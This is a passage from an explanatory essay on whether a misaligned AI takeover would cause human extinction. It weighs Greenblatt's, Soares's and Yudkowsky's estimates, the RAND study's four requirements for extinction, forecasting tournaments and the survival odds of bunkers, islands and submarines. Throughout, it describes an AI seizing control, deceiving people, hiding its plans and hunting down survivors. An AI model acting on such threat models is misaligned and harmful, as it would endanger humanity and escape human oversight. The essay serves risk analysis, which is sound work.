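In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about 51%. This figure averages very different outcomes, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity is the most likely death toll.

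The chance of extinction depends mostly on whether the AI has any motive to spare people. The table shows how the chance of extinction changes with the chance that the AI has this motive, if the 4% and 5% figures stay the same. It assumes that industrial expansion kills everyone if the AI lacks the motive and leaves some survivors if the AI has it. This is a simplification, but it reproduces Greenblatt's 15%.

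| Chance of at least a slight motive to spare people | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
| 95% | 13% |
| 85% (Greenblatt's figure) | 22% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 15% | 86% |
| 10% | 91% |

Doubling the 4% or the 5% would raise the chance of extinction by only three or four percentage points. But the expected death toll also depends heavily on how violent the takeover is. Greenblatt guesses that the takeover alone would kill about 25% of people on average, if industrial expansion did not cause extinction. He offers less support for this estimate than for any other important one.

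His own estimates have also changed. In an earlier discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people after taking over, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely. He later cut the 50% to about 20%. After publishing his notes, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity from about 25% to perhaps 35%. He attributed much of that change to uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

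His 85% looks fragile too. In replies to readers of the Redwood Research notes, he put the chance that an AI would care enough by itself at about 50% in one and 35% in another. He put the chance that trade would provide enough incentive at 75%, provided that the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If concern and trade were independent, 35% and 75% would give an 84% chance of at least one, close to his original 85%. But he accepts that they are correlated, since both are more likely if kindness is common among intelligent beings. An AI might also take no interest in acausal trade. The combined chance should therefore be somewhat below 84%.

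### What if the AI doesn't care at all?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people could burn the Earth's living matter for energy, as long as burning it yielded more energy than it took to collect. The Sun offers vastly more energy, but the AI could use both. If it left living things alone but enclosed the Sun, the Earth would freeze.

He adds that humans who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could rival the first even if people alone could not. Killing everyone would probably be easier than watching everyone forever, particularly if people kept trying to evade surveillance.

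Christiano accepts that a weak AI might kill for this reason, but thinks a powerful one would have little need to. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggests that an AI would still have enough resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every human. Killing people might take fewer resources than guarding them, but the difference would be so small that a slight wish to keep them alive could outweigh it.

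Soares's argument is convincing for a powerful AI that doesn't care about people at all. He acknowledges that the argument alone can't show that everyone would probably die, because it leaves open how likely such an AI is. He thinks getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

One reader of the Redwood Research notes reaches a similar conclusion. The reader finds Greenblatt's reasoning sensible but can't put the chance that an AI would care "even a little bit" above 10% to 15%. Only about 1 percentage point of this comes from preferences acquired in training, because the reader argues that developers who could make an AI value humans for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover. Most of the rest, 5 to 10 points, comes from possible trade with aliens. In the table above, a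 10% to 15% chance of a motive corresponds to around a 90% chance of extinction, so two people who agree about almost everything else can give very different estimates of that chance.

### Would a slight preference be enough?

Another reader of the Redwood Research notes questions whether caring slightly about people would lead an AI to spend even a tiny share of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but still choose one more galaxy over keeping humans.

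Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, like that of people who would give a small share of their wealth to a cause however rich they became and whatever else they could buy. He adds that even people who try to maximise the total good in the world probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critics answer that humans are only one example, and that minds produced in another way might lack any such restraint.

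Under this objection, the 85% has to cover an AI's willingness to save humanity even when that means giving up something it could otherwise have. The galaxies lost to even a short delay might be worth a great deal to it in absolute terms. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so both the optimistic and the pessimistic numbers come mostly from intuition about what kinds of minds training tends to produce.

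In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would have to care about people "in precisely the right way", and that few kinds of caring qualify. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the same site, they add that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. An AI would therefore be unlikely to keep people around as a means to something else.

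Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to distort one another. Many people want to preserve nature, but given the power, they might remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might also want to edit it. Or it might grant every human wish until somebody wished for the end of the world. It might decide that all animals count almost equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. They offer these scenarios as illustrations and expect that events would never get as far as any of them.

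Most of these examples are stronger evidence against a good future than against survival. People kept in an artificial habitat would be alive, even if Yudkowsky and Soares were right to call their situation a tragedy. Part of the disagreement is about what "survival" means. Soares does not count it as survival if an AI replaces people with an "improved" imitation of humanity, and Greenblatt might not either, since he counts extreme changes made without consent as death. The examples do weaken the argument that an AI that cares slightly about people would let people as we know them live. A commercial AI trained on human writing might well acquire some interest in humans, but it is much less clear that this interest would lead it to leave them as they are.

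### Would the death toll fall somewhere in the middle?

One critic of Greenblatt's notes expects a superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. The critic gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of humanity, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it leaves nobody alive or only a tiny group of captives. These figures include outcomes with no takeover. If there is a takeover, the critic expects about 89% of people to die.

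The main reason is that people would fight back. Greenblatt's calculation includes cases in which factories kill billions of people while the AI tolerates the rest. The critic doubts that people would let the oceans boil without resisting. Either they would defeat the AI early, or it would have a reason to wipe them out. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals can hold down the death toll of a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians until it collapses.

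The critic also compares the range of outcomes to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. But that pattern reflects the forces in a crash, so it is very weak evidence about how an AI would choose to treat people. The critic's point about resistance is stronger, though it assumes people would still be able to resist. An AI that had gradually taken control of the police, armies and factories could move people into shelters before most of them understood what was happening.

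The 89% also seems to depend on which outcomes count as takeovers. The calculation gives almost exactly 89% if takeovers make up the 29% and 8% groups and half of humanity dies on average in the 8% group, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 0.89. Under those assumptions, almost no takeovers would kill less than 1% of people. Greenblatt thinks such a takeover is quite possible. Someone who agreed with him could accept that the death toll would be either very low or very high, and still reject the 89%.

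### Why permission to live is not escape

If an AI let people live, their survival would depend on its aims. A bunker owner and a city dweller would be in the same position, since the AI could save or kill either. Wealth and preparation might help someone survive the fighting, but they would not give the AI a reason to shut down its factories afterwards.

Hiding could make things worse. If the AI saved people by moving them into shelters while it made the Earth's surface unlivable, anyone it failed to find would be left outside. And if it tolerated humans only because it could watch them closely enough to stop them from building a rival, it could not safely tolerate a group it was unable to watch.

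The survivors might be captives. Greenblatt's ways of keeping people physically alive with the fewest resources involve shelters that the AI builds and supplies, and Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a "terrarium". Uploaded people would depend on the AI even more, because it could pause or alter them. One reader suspects that many people, especially those who believe in an afterlife, would fear being uploaded and kept in an alien zoo more than dying.

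Survivors might not be held captive, though. Greenblatt argues that once an AI had spread widely, it could give humans an entire star and lose almost nothing, since most of the loss from sparing them comes from the delay at the start. People might then live long and comfortable lives, but they would still be disempowered.

The people living under even a generous arrangement could not enforce it. If the AI's aims changed, or it built a successor with different aims, they would have no way to hold either system to the original decision to let them live.

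## How hard is it to kill every human being?

To leave nobody alive, an AI would have to kill more than eight billion people, including those in deserts, on polar coasts and in forests where outsiders never go. Many sceptics think the case for extinction fails here because, even if an AI might kill most of humanity, the last few thousand people would be far harder to kill than the first few billion.

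In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The team did not consider whether an AI would try to kill everyone, and counted only scenarios that left no survivors.

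### Nuclear war, disease and deliberate warming

Vermeer's team looked at three threats that people often describe as existential, and asked how an AI might exploit each of them.

An AI could contribute to a nuclear war if a government gave it a role in launch decisions, if it deceived the people who make those decisions, or if it broke into the systems that control the weapons. The nine nuclear powers together have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer argues that even if an AI launched them all, some people would probably survive. The explosions could not hit everyone directly, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

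Researchers disagree about how many people a nuclear war would kill. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews rival models of nuclear winter. One team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, while another expects less soot and milder effects. Even under the first estimate, around 3 billion people could survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats.

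These conclusions apply to the weapons that exist now. According to The Debrief, Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, said that a country could apparently build an arsenal capable of causing extinction "if it really wanted to". An AI with its own mines and factories might be able to do the same.

The RAND team found disease more worrying. Vermeer writes that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, and that an AI could help spread it around the world. But the team could not determine whether extinction was likely, because some communities would isolate themselves.

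Vermeer thinks ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. However, industry can make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. He estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people produce each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report, which calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The RAND team adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

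The warming scenario is a serious problem for the argument from dispersal. Scattered people are hard to bomb or infect, but they share one atmosphere, as in the earlier example of waste heat from a machine economy. The main obstacle is making the gas without being stopped.

### What an AI would need

Vermeer's team concludes that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

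- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Secrecy matters because these threats would take time to build up. Nobody could quickly produce hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas, and the planet would take even longer to heat. People who noticed could shut the factories or cut the power, if they still controlled them. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident, but that using them to cause extinction would be immensely difficult.

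The first requirement, intent, is the most open to dispute. It seems right for the three methods the RAND team studied, since nobody would make that much of a powerful greenhouse gas by mistake. But the team did not test the scenario in which everyone dies as a side effect of industrial expansion, so its claim that extinction requires intent doesn't cover every kind of AI takeover.

### How many people would survive?

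There are about 8.2 billion people in the world, so even a tiny survival rate would leave many alive. The table shows how many people would survive at different death rates, and how many survivors a city of one million would have if the deaths were spread evenly.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors worldwide | Survivors in a city of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 billion | 500,000 |
| 90% | 820 million | 100,000 |
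| 99% | 82 million | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 100 |
| 99.99994% | about 5,000 | fewer than one, on average |

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. He also cites an estimate that diseases European colonists carried to the Americas killed about 90% of the people already living there. That was one of the worst disasters in human history, and the same death rate worldwide today would leave 820 million people alive.

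The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the forecasting exercise mentioned earlier, defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. To meet that definition, a cause of death would have to spare no more than about one person in 1.6 million. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 820,000 survivors, 164 times that threshold.

These totals can mislead, because survivors need one another. If 99.99% of people died at random, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor on average, and about 95% of villages with 500 people would have none. Most survivors would know nobody else alive. They would have to find each other, feed themselves and bring up children with whatever skills they had. If the 820,000 survivors instead lived in 820 intact communities of a thousand, they would already have families, farms and people who knew how to run them. Their chance of recovery would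 be much better, although the death toll would be the same.

Conservation biologists use the term "minimum viable population" for the smallest group that has a good chance of surviving for a given length of time. One failed harvest or epidemic could wipe out a very small group. It might also have too few women of childbearing age, and inbreeding could damage the health of later generations. Vermeer thinks "a few thousand people" could eventually revive the species, but he doesn't explain in his article how he got that figure. The number needed would depend on the survivors' ages, how close together they lived and what the disaster had done to their surroundings.

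Prehistory is a less useful guide than people once thought. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that more recent evidence makes it unlikely that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago almost wiped out humanity. If it had, as scientists used to suspect, it would have shown that our species could recover from very low numbers.

If a small group survived the early years, its numbers could recover quickly compared with how long humans have existed. If nothing kept killing people, a population of 5,000 that grew by 1% a year would reach one million in about 530 years and today's total in about 1,440.

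### Why isolated communities are the main obstacle

A pathogen can kill only the people it reaches. Suppose one person in a thousand, or 8.2 million people, lived in communities with no contact with the outside world during a pandemic. If the disease killed 99.99% of everyone else, about 820,000 of those exposed would survive, along with all 8.2 million who were isolated. Making the disease 100% lethal would reduce the number of survivors only from about 9 million to 8.2 million. Beyond a certain point, an attacker would gain much more from reaching isolated people than from making the disease deadlier.

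Some communities are already isolated, and others would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening. The latter would be protected only if they noticed in time. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes research on a "stealth" pandemic, which would spread to most of humanity before people recognised the danger. Towns that closed their roads after the first deaths might do so too late, but a group that already had no visitors would still be safe.

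To kill everyone, an AI would have to go after these groups individually. By then, the pandemic would have killed many of the people who kept its computers running. The Sociable quotes the RAND team's judgement that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". This is the study's strongest argument, but it would not apply to an AI that had already replaced its human workers with robots.

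### More than one attack

Vermeer's team mostly considered its three threats separately, but acknowledged that "a capable adversarial actor might choose to employ multiple methods together", in which case each method could be less deadly. For instance, a pathogen would no longer need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then destroyed the remaining population centres. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise thinks disease is most likely to cause extinction in combination with something else.

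Repeated attacks could come much closer to killing everyone than a single attack. If each attack killed 99% of the people still alive, the first would leave 82 million people, the second 820,000, the third 8,200 and the fourth about 82.

A second attack would be less effective than the first if it used the same method. The survivors of a pandemic would be people with natural resistance or people the disease couldn't reach, and another release of the same pathogen might miss them too. A different method could kill them. An isolated farming community might survive a pandemic and then starve in a nuclear winter, and a community with large food stores might survive both and then die in extreme heat. Remoteness protects against some of these dangers, but no place is equally safe from all of them.

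Survivors might also die without another attack. The RAND team warns that a much smaller population, without hospitals, trade or emergency aid, would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The risk of extinction could be high even if enough people had survived to rebuild. But some groups might adapt to the harsher conditions and grow again. Humanity's survival could remain uncertain for generations.

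All this assumes the attacker can keep attacking. A human terrorist group might release a disease once and then die of it. An AI could attack repeatedly only if it could keep running without people, which is the fourth item on the RAND team's list.

### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, published a reply called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that Vermeer's team used the wrong threshold. Conquerors usually take over a country by killing or disabling enough people to make resistance look pointless, rather than by killing everyone. Afterwards they can do what they like.

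The Observatory gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. The deaths amounted to about 0.013% of its population, or roughly one million people as a share of today's world. An AI might need even less violence if it could use the media to manipulate people's beliefs, or take money from banks and hire people. Once it was in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

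The Rotterdam comparison is limited because German troops were already fighting inside the Netherlands, and most Dutch people could expect to survive an occupation. People who believed their conqueror intended to kill them all would have much less reason to surrender. A government also cannot surrender on behalf of isolated forest tribes that don't know it exists. The example shows that taking control can require very few deaths, but not that an AI could do it easily.

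The second half of the argument is stronger, because most of the obstacles on the RAND team's list become weaker after a takeover. The AI would already control the factories and weapons. Since nobody could stop it, it would no longer need to hide and could keep searching for as long as necessary. If 820,000 people were in hiding and the AI found and killed a tenth of those remaining each year, fewer than 5,000 would be left after about 50 years, and probably nobody after about 130. The search could take much longer than that, since the last groups would presumably be the hardest to find.

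The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence would not be limited to nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases. Vermeer's team was trying to predict the plans of something far cleverer than its members, so their failure to think of a fourth method is only weak evidence that none exists. One reader answered that even a superintelligence would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should have named one that would work. The complaint is fair, because the Observatory's reply gives no worked example. But the industrial expansion described earlier is a possible fourth method.

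The two sides are partly answering different questions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' fears into people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. The RAND study is most convincing about the first, or about an AI that attacks while humans still run the world. It gives good reasons to think that such an attack would leave survivors, but it barely addresses an AI that has already taken control of the world.

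The Observatory shows why surviving the first attack might not be enough, but it assumes, without showing, that an AI would win and would want everyone dead afterwards. The second assumption is far from certain, as Ryan Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover. If an AI did take over permanently and wanted to eliminate people, dispersal would probably only delay extinction.

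### What forecasters made of the difficulty

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament often gave the difficulty of killing everyone as a reason for low estimates, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the tournament. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mainly about short-term political and economic questions.

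One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. Those tribes alone would exceed the tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors. Another team argued that an AI would have no more reason to exterminate remote villagers than the world's raccoons, since neither could threaten it. That is a reason to doubt that an AI would hunt the villagers down, but they would still die if the planet overheated. Some forecasters answered that an advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has yet imagined.

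The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A "catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The last column is the chance of extinction divided by the chance of catastrophe, a rough guide to how likely the forecasters thought each kind of catastrophe was to end in extinction.

| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
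|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural causes such as asteroids, superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, yet they thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Apparently they thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than other catastrophes to go on to kill nearly everyone. One plausible reason is that an AI, unlike soot or a virus, can search for survivors. The ratios are approximate, because they compare medians from separate questions and the pathogen figures come from a survey conducted after the tournament.

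These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because they closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrived by 2070. On the same assumption, they gave a 3% probability of extinction by 2200.

There are also reasons to doubt that people can estimate such small chances. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would probably be smaller among the tournament's participants. The experts were also not a neutral sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective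 altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of argument between superforecasters and experts, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It found that the two groups had done about equally well overall, so their record so far doesn't settle their disagreement.

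A later survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording. Those outcomes include permanent disempowerment, so we can infer little from the answers about how hard the researchers think it would be to kill everyone.

In 2023 Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to debate for eight weeks. The worried group ended with a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. One of their main disagreements was whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the death of half of humanity or widespread misery, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the worried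 group and 30% for the sceptics.

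## What could a bunker, an island or a submarine protect against?

Isolated villages would survive many disasters by luck. A small group of researchers has asked whether people could arrange the same protection on purpose, by building refuges or preparing places that are already hard to reach. Most of their work concerns nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics. When they mention a hostile superintelligence, they usually list it in a sentence or two among the disasters that no refuge would withstand. But their detailed studies of how long refuges last and what they can keep out are enough to work out how each kind of refuge would fare against AI.

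### What does a refuge need?

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, describes building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilisation recover when people outside could not.

Many disasters fail one of these tests. Even the strongest earthquake would leave enough people and resources to recover without a refuge, a case Beckstead calls "underkill". In cases of "overkill", the people inside the refuge die too. He puts "runaway AI" in this group, along with alien invasion, because such forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". He writes little else about AI. He also thinks refuges do little against very long-lasting environmental damage, since people would eventually have to come out and live in it.

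Beckstead finds very few disasters in which a refuge might hold the only survivors. The best candidates are a pandemic engineered to kill everyone and a nuclear weapon built to spread long-lasting fallout, and he doubts that either would kill everyone outside. If society collapsed, he expects more than one person in 10,000 would survive outside a refuge. The refuge would then contain only a small share of the world's remaining food, tools and skills. Its advantage would be that its people had all of these in one place and were already organised.

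In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), Turchin and Green think Beckstead underestimates the risk of engineered pandemics and radioactive contamination, because new technology could make both much more likely within 20 years. If AI reduces the skill an attacker needs to cause a pandemic, it is safer to assume they are right about that risk.

In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) favour "surface-independent" refuges, which can support their occupants without any contact with the Earth's surface. This isolation would protect people from the disaster and from dangerous survivors outside, but it creates engineering problems. Baum and colleagues suggest making some food chemically so that less has to be grown. An underground refuge must also get rid of the heat from its people and machines or it will overheat.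 Baum and colleagues consider sending this heat to the surface, into rock or groundwater, or into a glacier. Digging deeper makes cooling harder, because the ground warms by about 25 °C with each kilometre of depth. For this reason, Turchin and Green consider shelters more than a kilometre down extremely difficult to build.

A refuge protects only the people who are inside when the danger arrives. The American government spent billions of dollars during the Cold War on bunkers for its leaders, but Beckstead notes that the leaders might not have time to reach them after a missile launch. A disease that spreads unnoticed is a worse problem, because people might carry it into the shelter. A permanently staffed refuge avoids the last-minute rush, but its staff have to be rotated. Missile submarines change crews about every three months, so a disease that circulated unnoticed for longer than that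 could get aboard all of them.

The occupants also have to be able to rebuild. The researcher Jason Matheny, quoted by Beckstead, cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that a refuge permanently housing as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances in a range of disasters. Matheny adds that fewer than 100 founders populated the Americas and Polynesia. At the growth rate of 1% a year used earlier, 100 people would take about 1,800 years to reach today's population.

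Ecologists often use a "50/500 rule", by which a species needs at least 50 breeding individuals to avoid harmful inbreeding and 500 to keep adapting over the long term. Turchin and Green think that a submarine crew of 155 could be enough to restart civilisation, but that any small accident might reduce it below the number needed.

Survivors would also need the right skills. Hanson warned in 2008 that a hundred people could not support an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one. Their machines would soon break down, and their books would describe a way of life they could no longer lead. He said it might make sense to "stock a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers". Beckstead replied that many such people already live in isolated places and would probably survive without a bunker.

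Finally, the hazard has to end before the refuge fails. Turchin and Green think refuges would be useless if the living world did not return to normal within 10 to 50 years. Every shelter and submarine in use today would run out of supplies long before then.

### How long would each kind last?

**Deep shelters.** Switzerland has 300,000 communal bunkers, which reportedly had room for its whole population of 7.6 million and a million more. Beckstead reports that they hold enough food and basic fuel for four and a half months. Radius Engineering, a private shelter builder, claims that its shelters can protect 8 to 200 adults for six months to five years. Vivos, a competitor, plans for one year of food. Beckstead finds that government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year's supply. The people inside stay isolated only until the food or fuel runs out, or until people outside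 break in. Bunkers also can't move, and an enemy may already know where they are.

**Filtered-air shelters** are much simpler. Rob Price of Business Insider interviewed an AI researcher who was planning one and asked to be called only "Henry". A Chinese translation of the article appears in the blog post *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026). Henry plans to start with a ready-made tent for growing plants indoors and stack several high-grade filters in front of the air intake. A fan would keep the pressure slightly higher inside than outside, so air would leak out through any gaps instead of in. He expects to pay less than $10,000, including three years' food.

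The tent could keep out airborne disease, which is what Henry wants it for. Filtered fresh air flows through it all the time, so it doesn't need to make oxygen or remove carbon dioxide as a submarine must. But it would offer no protection against a blast, extreme heat or an intruder. Electricity or water might run out before food, since the fan needs power and a person who drank three litres of water a day would need more than three tonnes over three years. A family in the tent might also survive a pandemic without being able to rebuild anything, so it would be a good shelter for them but would not meet Beckstead's test for a refuge.

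**Islands.** Many islands already have large populations and farms. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared 20 island states that have more than 250,000 people and no land borders. The comparison covered nine areas that matter for resilience, including location, population and resources. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. New Zealand Geographic's *Aotearoa's ark* quotes Boyd and Wilson as saying the others were "all well behind".

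A follow-up study, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, combined 14 global indices into a score between 0 and 1. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. Newswise, which publishes research announcements, lists Japan and Cuba next. These scores compare countries, so 0.71 doesn't mean a 71% chance of survival. The scores also depend on how much weight each factor gets, which Boyd and Wilson left for further research in 2020. They also had not yet explored how quickly each country could close its borders, which could decide whether being an island helps at all.

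COVID-19 soon provided a test. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reports that islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. During 2020 and 2021, places that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal, while the others had 166.5 more. This is good evidence that isolation works against a disease. However, a much deadlier disease would not leave nearly everyone alive to run the ports, farms and hospitals, as COVID-19 did.

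In a literature review, Jehn and colleagues looked for the places that would best withstand a wide range of catastrophes. They reviewed 75 of the 3,200 documents returned by a database search, plus 77 that experts suggested. They found nowhere resilient to every hazard they considered, which included nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks and pandemics, but not an AI takeover. Australia came up most often as a resilient place, but they acknowledge that this is partly because a small group of researchers has concentrated on Australia and New Zealand. One of those researchers, Matt Boyd, is also an author of the review, so it is not a fully independent check on his rankings.

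An island's remoteness can keep out a disease, but it also leaves the island far from help if its power stations or fuel supplies fail. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, found that some islands could apparently feed themselves even after a severe loss of sunlight. But New Zealand, their case study, has weaknesses in its energy supply and in the manufacture of essential components, so its society could break down quickly if trade stopped. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands have little industry to lose and produce more food than they need. Jehn and colleagues think both countries could maintain traditional ways of life after a global catastrophe. An island might therefore keep people alive indefinitely, but not necessarily with modern medicine or electricity.

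**Submarines.** Among existing refuges, nuclear submarines depend least on the surface. They can make oxygen and fresh water from seawater, but the longest any is known to have stayed underwater is about three months. Turchin and Green guess that between 35 and 70 are at sea at any time.

Turchin and Green calculate that an American Ohio-class submarine could carry about five years of supplies if the navy removed its 24 missiles. The missiles weigh 1,416 tonnes in total, and a crew of 155 would use 775 kilograms of supplies a day, or 5 kilograms each. Stricter rationing would add little time, because corrosion and wear probably limit a submarine to about five years without an overhaul in port.

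Rebuilding an old submarine as a refuge might cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Turchin and Green also imagine an "Ark" that could support 2,000 to 5,000 people for 10 to 100 years, but nobody has built anything like it. Existing submarine crews include too few women to sustain a population. Turchin and Green guess, without a calculation, that submarines would have a 1% to 10% chance of ensuring human survival, depending on the disaster.

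People could also combine these refuges. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* proposes basing a nuclear submarine at an island with underground bunkers. The crew could stay at sea during the worst of a disaster and then come ashore somewhere with soil and a harbour.

### How would they fare in the four AI scenarios?

The table applies these findings to the four kinds of AI catastrophe described at the start. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested a refuge against any of these events.

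| Refuge | How long it lasts | What ends its isolation | Human attack assisted by AI | Limited rogue-AI incident | Gradual loss of control | Sudden AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep shelter | Usually a year or less; one maker claims up to five years | Food or fuel runs out, or others break in | Helps, if people enter in time and nobody targets it | Helps for months | No help | Delays the danger at most |
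| Filtered-air shelter | Three years' food in Henry's plan | Power, filters or water fail | Helps against airborne disease only | The stored food helps; the filters don't | No help | Delays the danger at most |
| Remote island | Indefinitely for food in some places; less for fuel and medicine | Travellers arrive, or people need trade | Helps, if the borders close in time | Mixed: local food, but far from aid | No help | Delays the danger at most |
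| Submarine | About three months now; perhaps five years after a refit | Food runs out, then the hull and machinery wear out | Helps a healthy crew already at sea | Helps, but only the crew | No help | Delays the danger at most |

Most designs help against a pandemic because a pathogen can't search for survivors, and a filter, a closed border or a few hundred metres of seawater can block most of its routes to them. The danger would usually fade with time, but a disease might persist in animals, and Turchin and Green doubt that refuges would help against an engineered pandemic that harmed many species at once. People who started a pandemic deliberately could also attack a known bunker directly.

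In a limited rogue-AI incident, such as a cyberattack on power grids, people would mainly need food, water and heat until engineers repaired the damage. A shelter with a few months' supplies would help, and so would a well-stocked house. Jehn and colleagues point out that cities depend on constant deliveries, while farmers who use little fertiliser or pesticide could continue much as before. Old equipment can also help. When Russian cyberattacks disrupted the digital controls of Ukraine's grid, operators could go back to running it by hand.

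Refuges might even help against an AI that tried to kill everyone, if it could not keep itself running. Turchin and Green describe a computer virus, with some elements of AI, that turns the world's robots and military drones against people. They expect the attack to end once the machines run out of energy and can't build replacements, and they think submarines in deep, remote waters could survive it. The RAND study made a similar point about AI that still needs people to maintain its infrastructure. A refuge that lasted for months could outlive such an AI if it attacked before it could do without them.

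No refuge in the table protects against the gradual scenario, because it may never involve a period of danger that people can wait out. If governments and companies were handing their decisions to machines, someone who spent five years in a bunker would come out to find machines making more of those decisions. Staying outside such a system for good would require a working community and some independence from the wider economy, not just stored food.

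### Why would a takeover be different?

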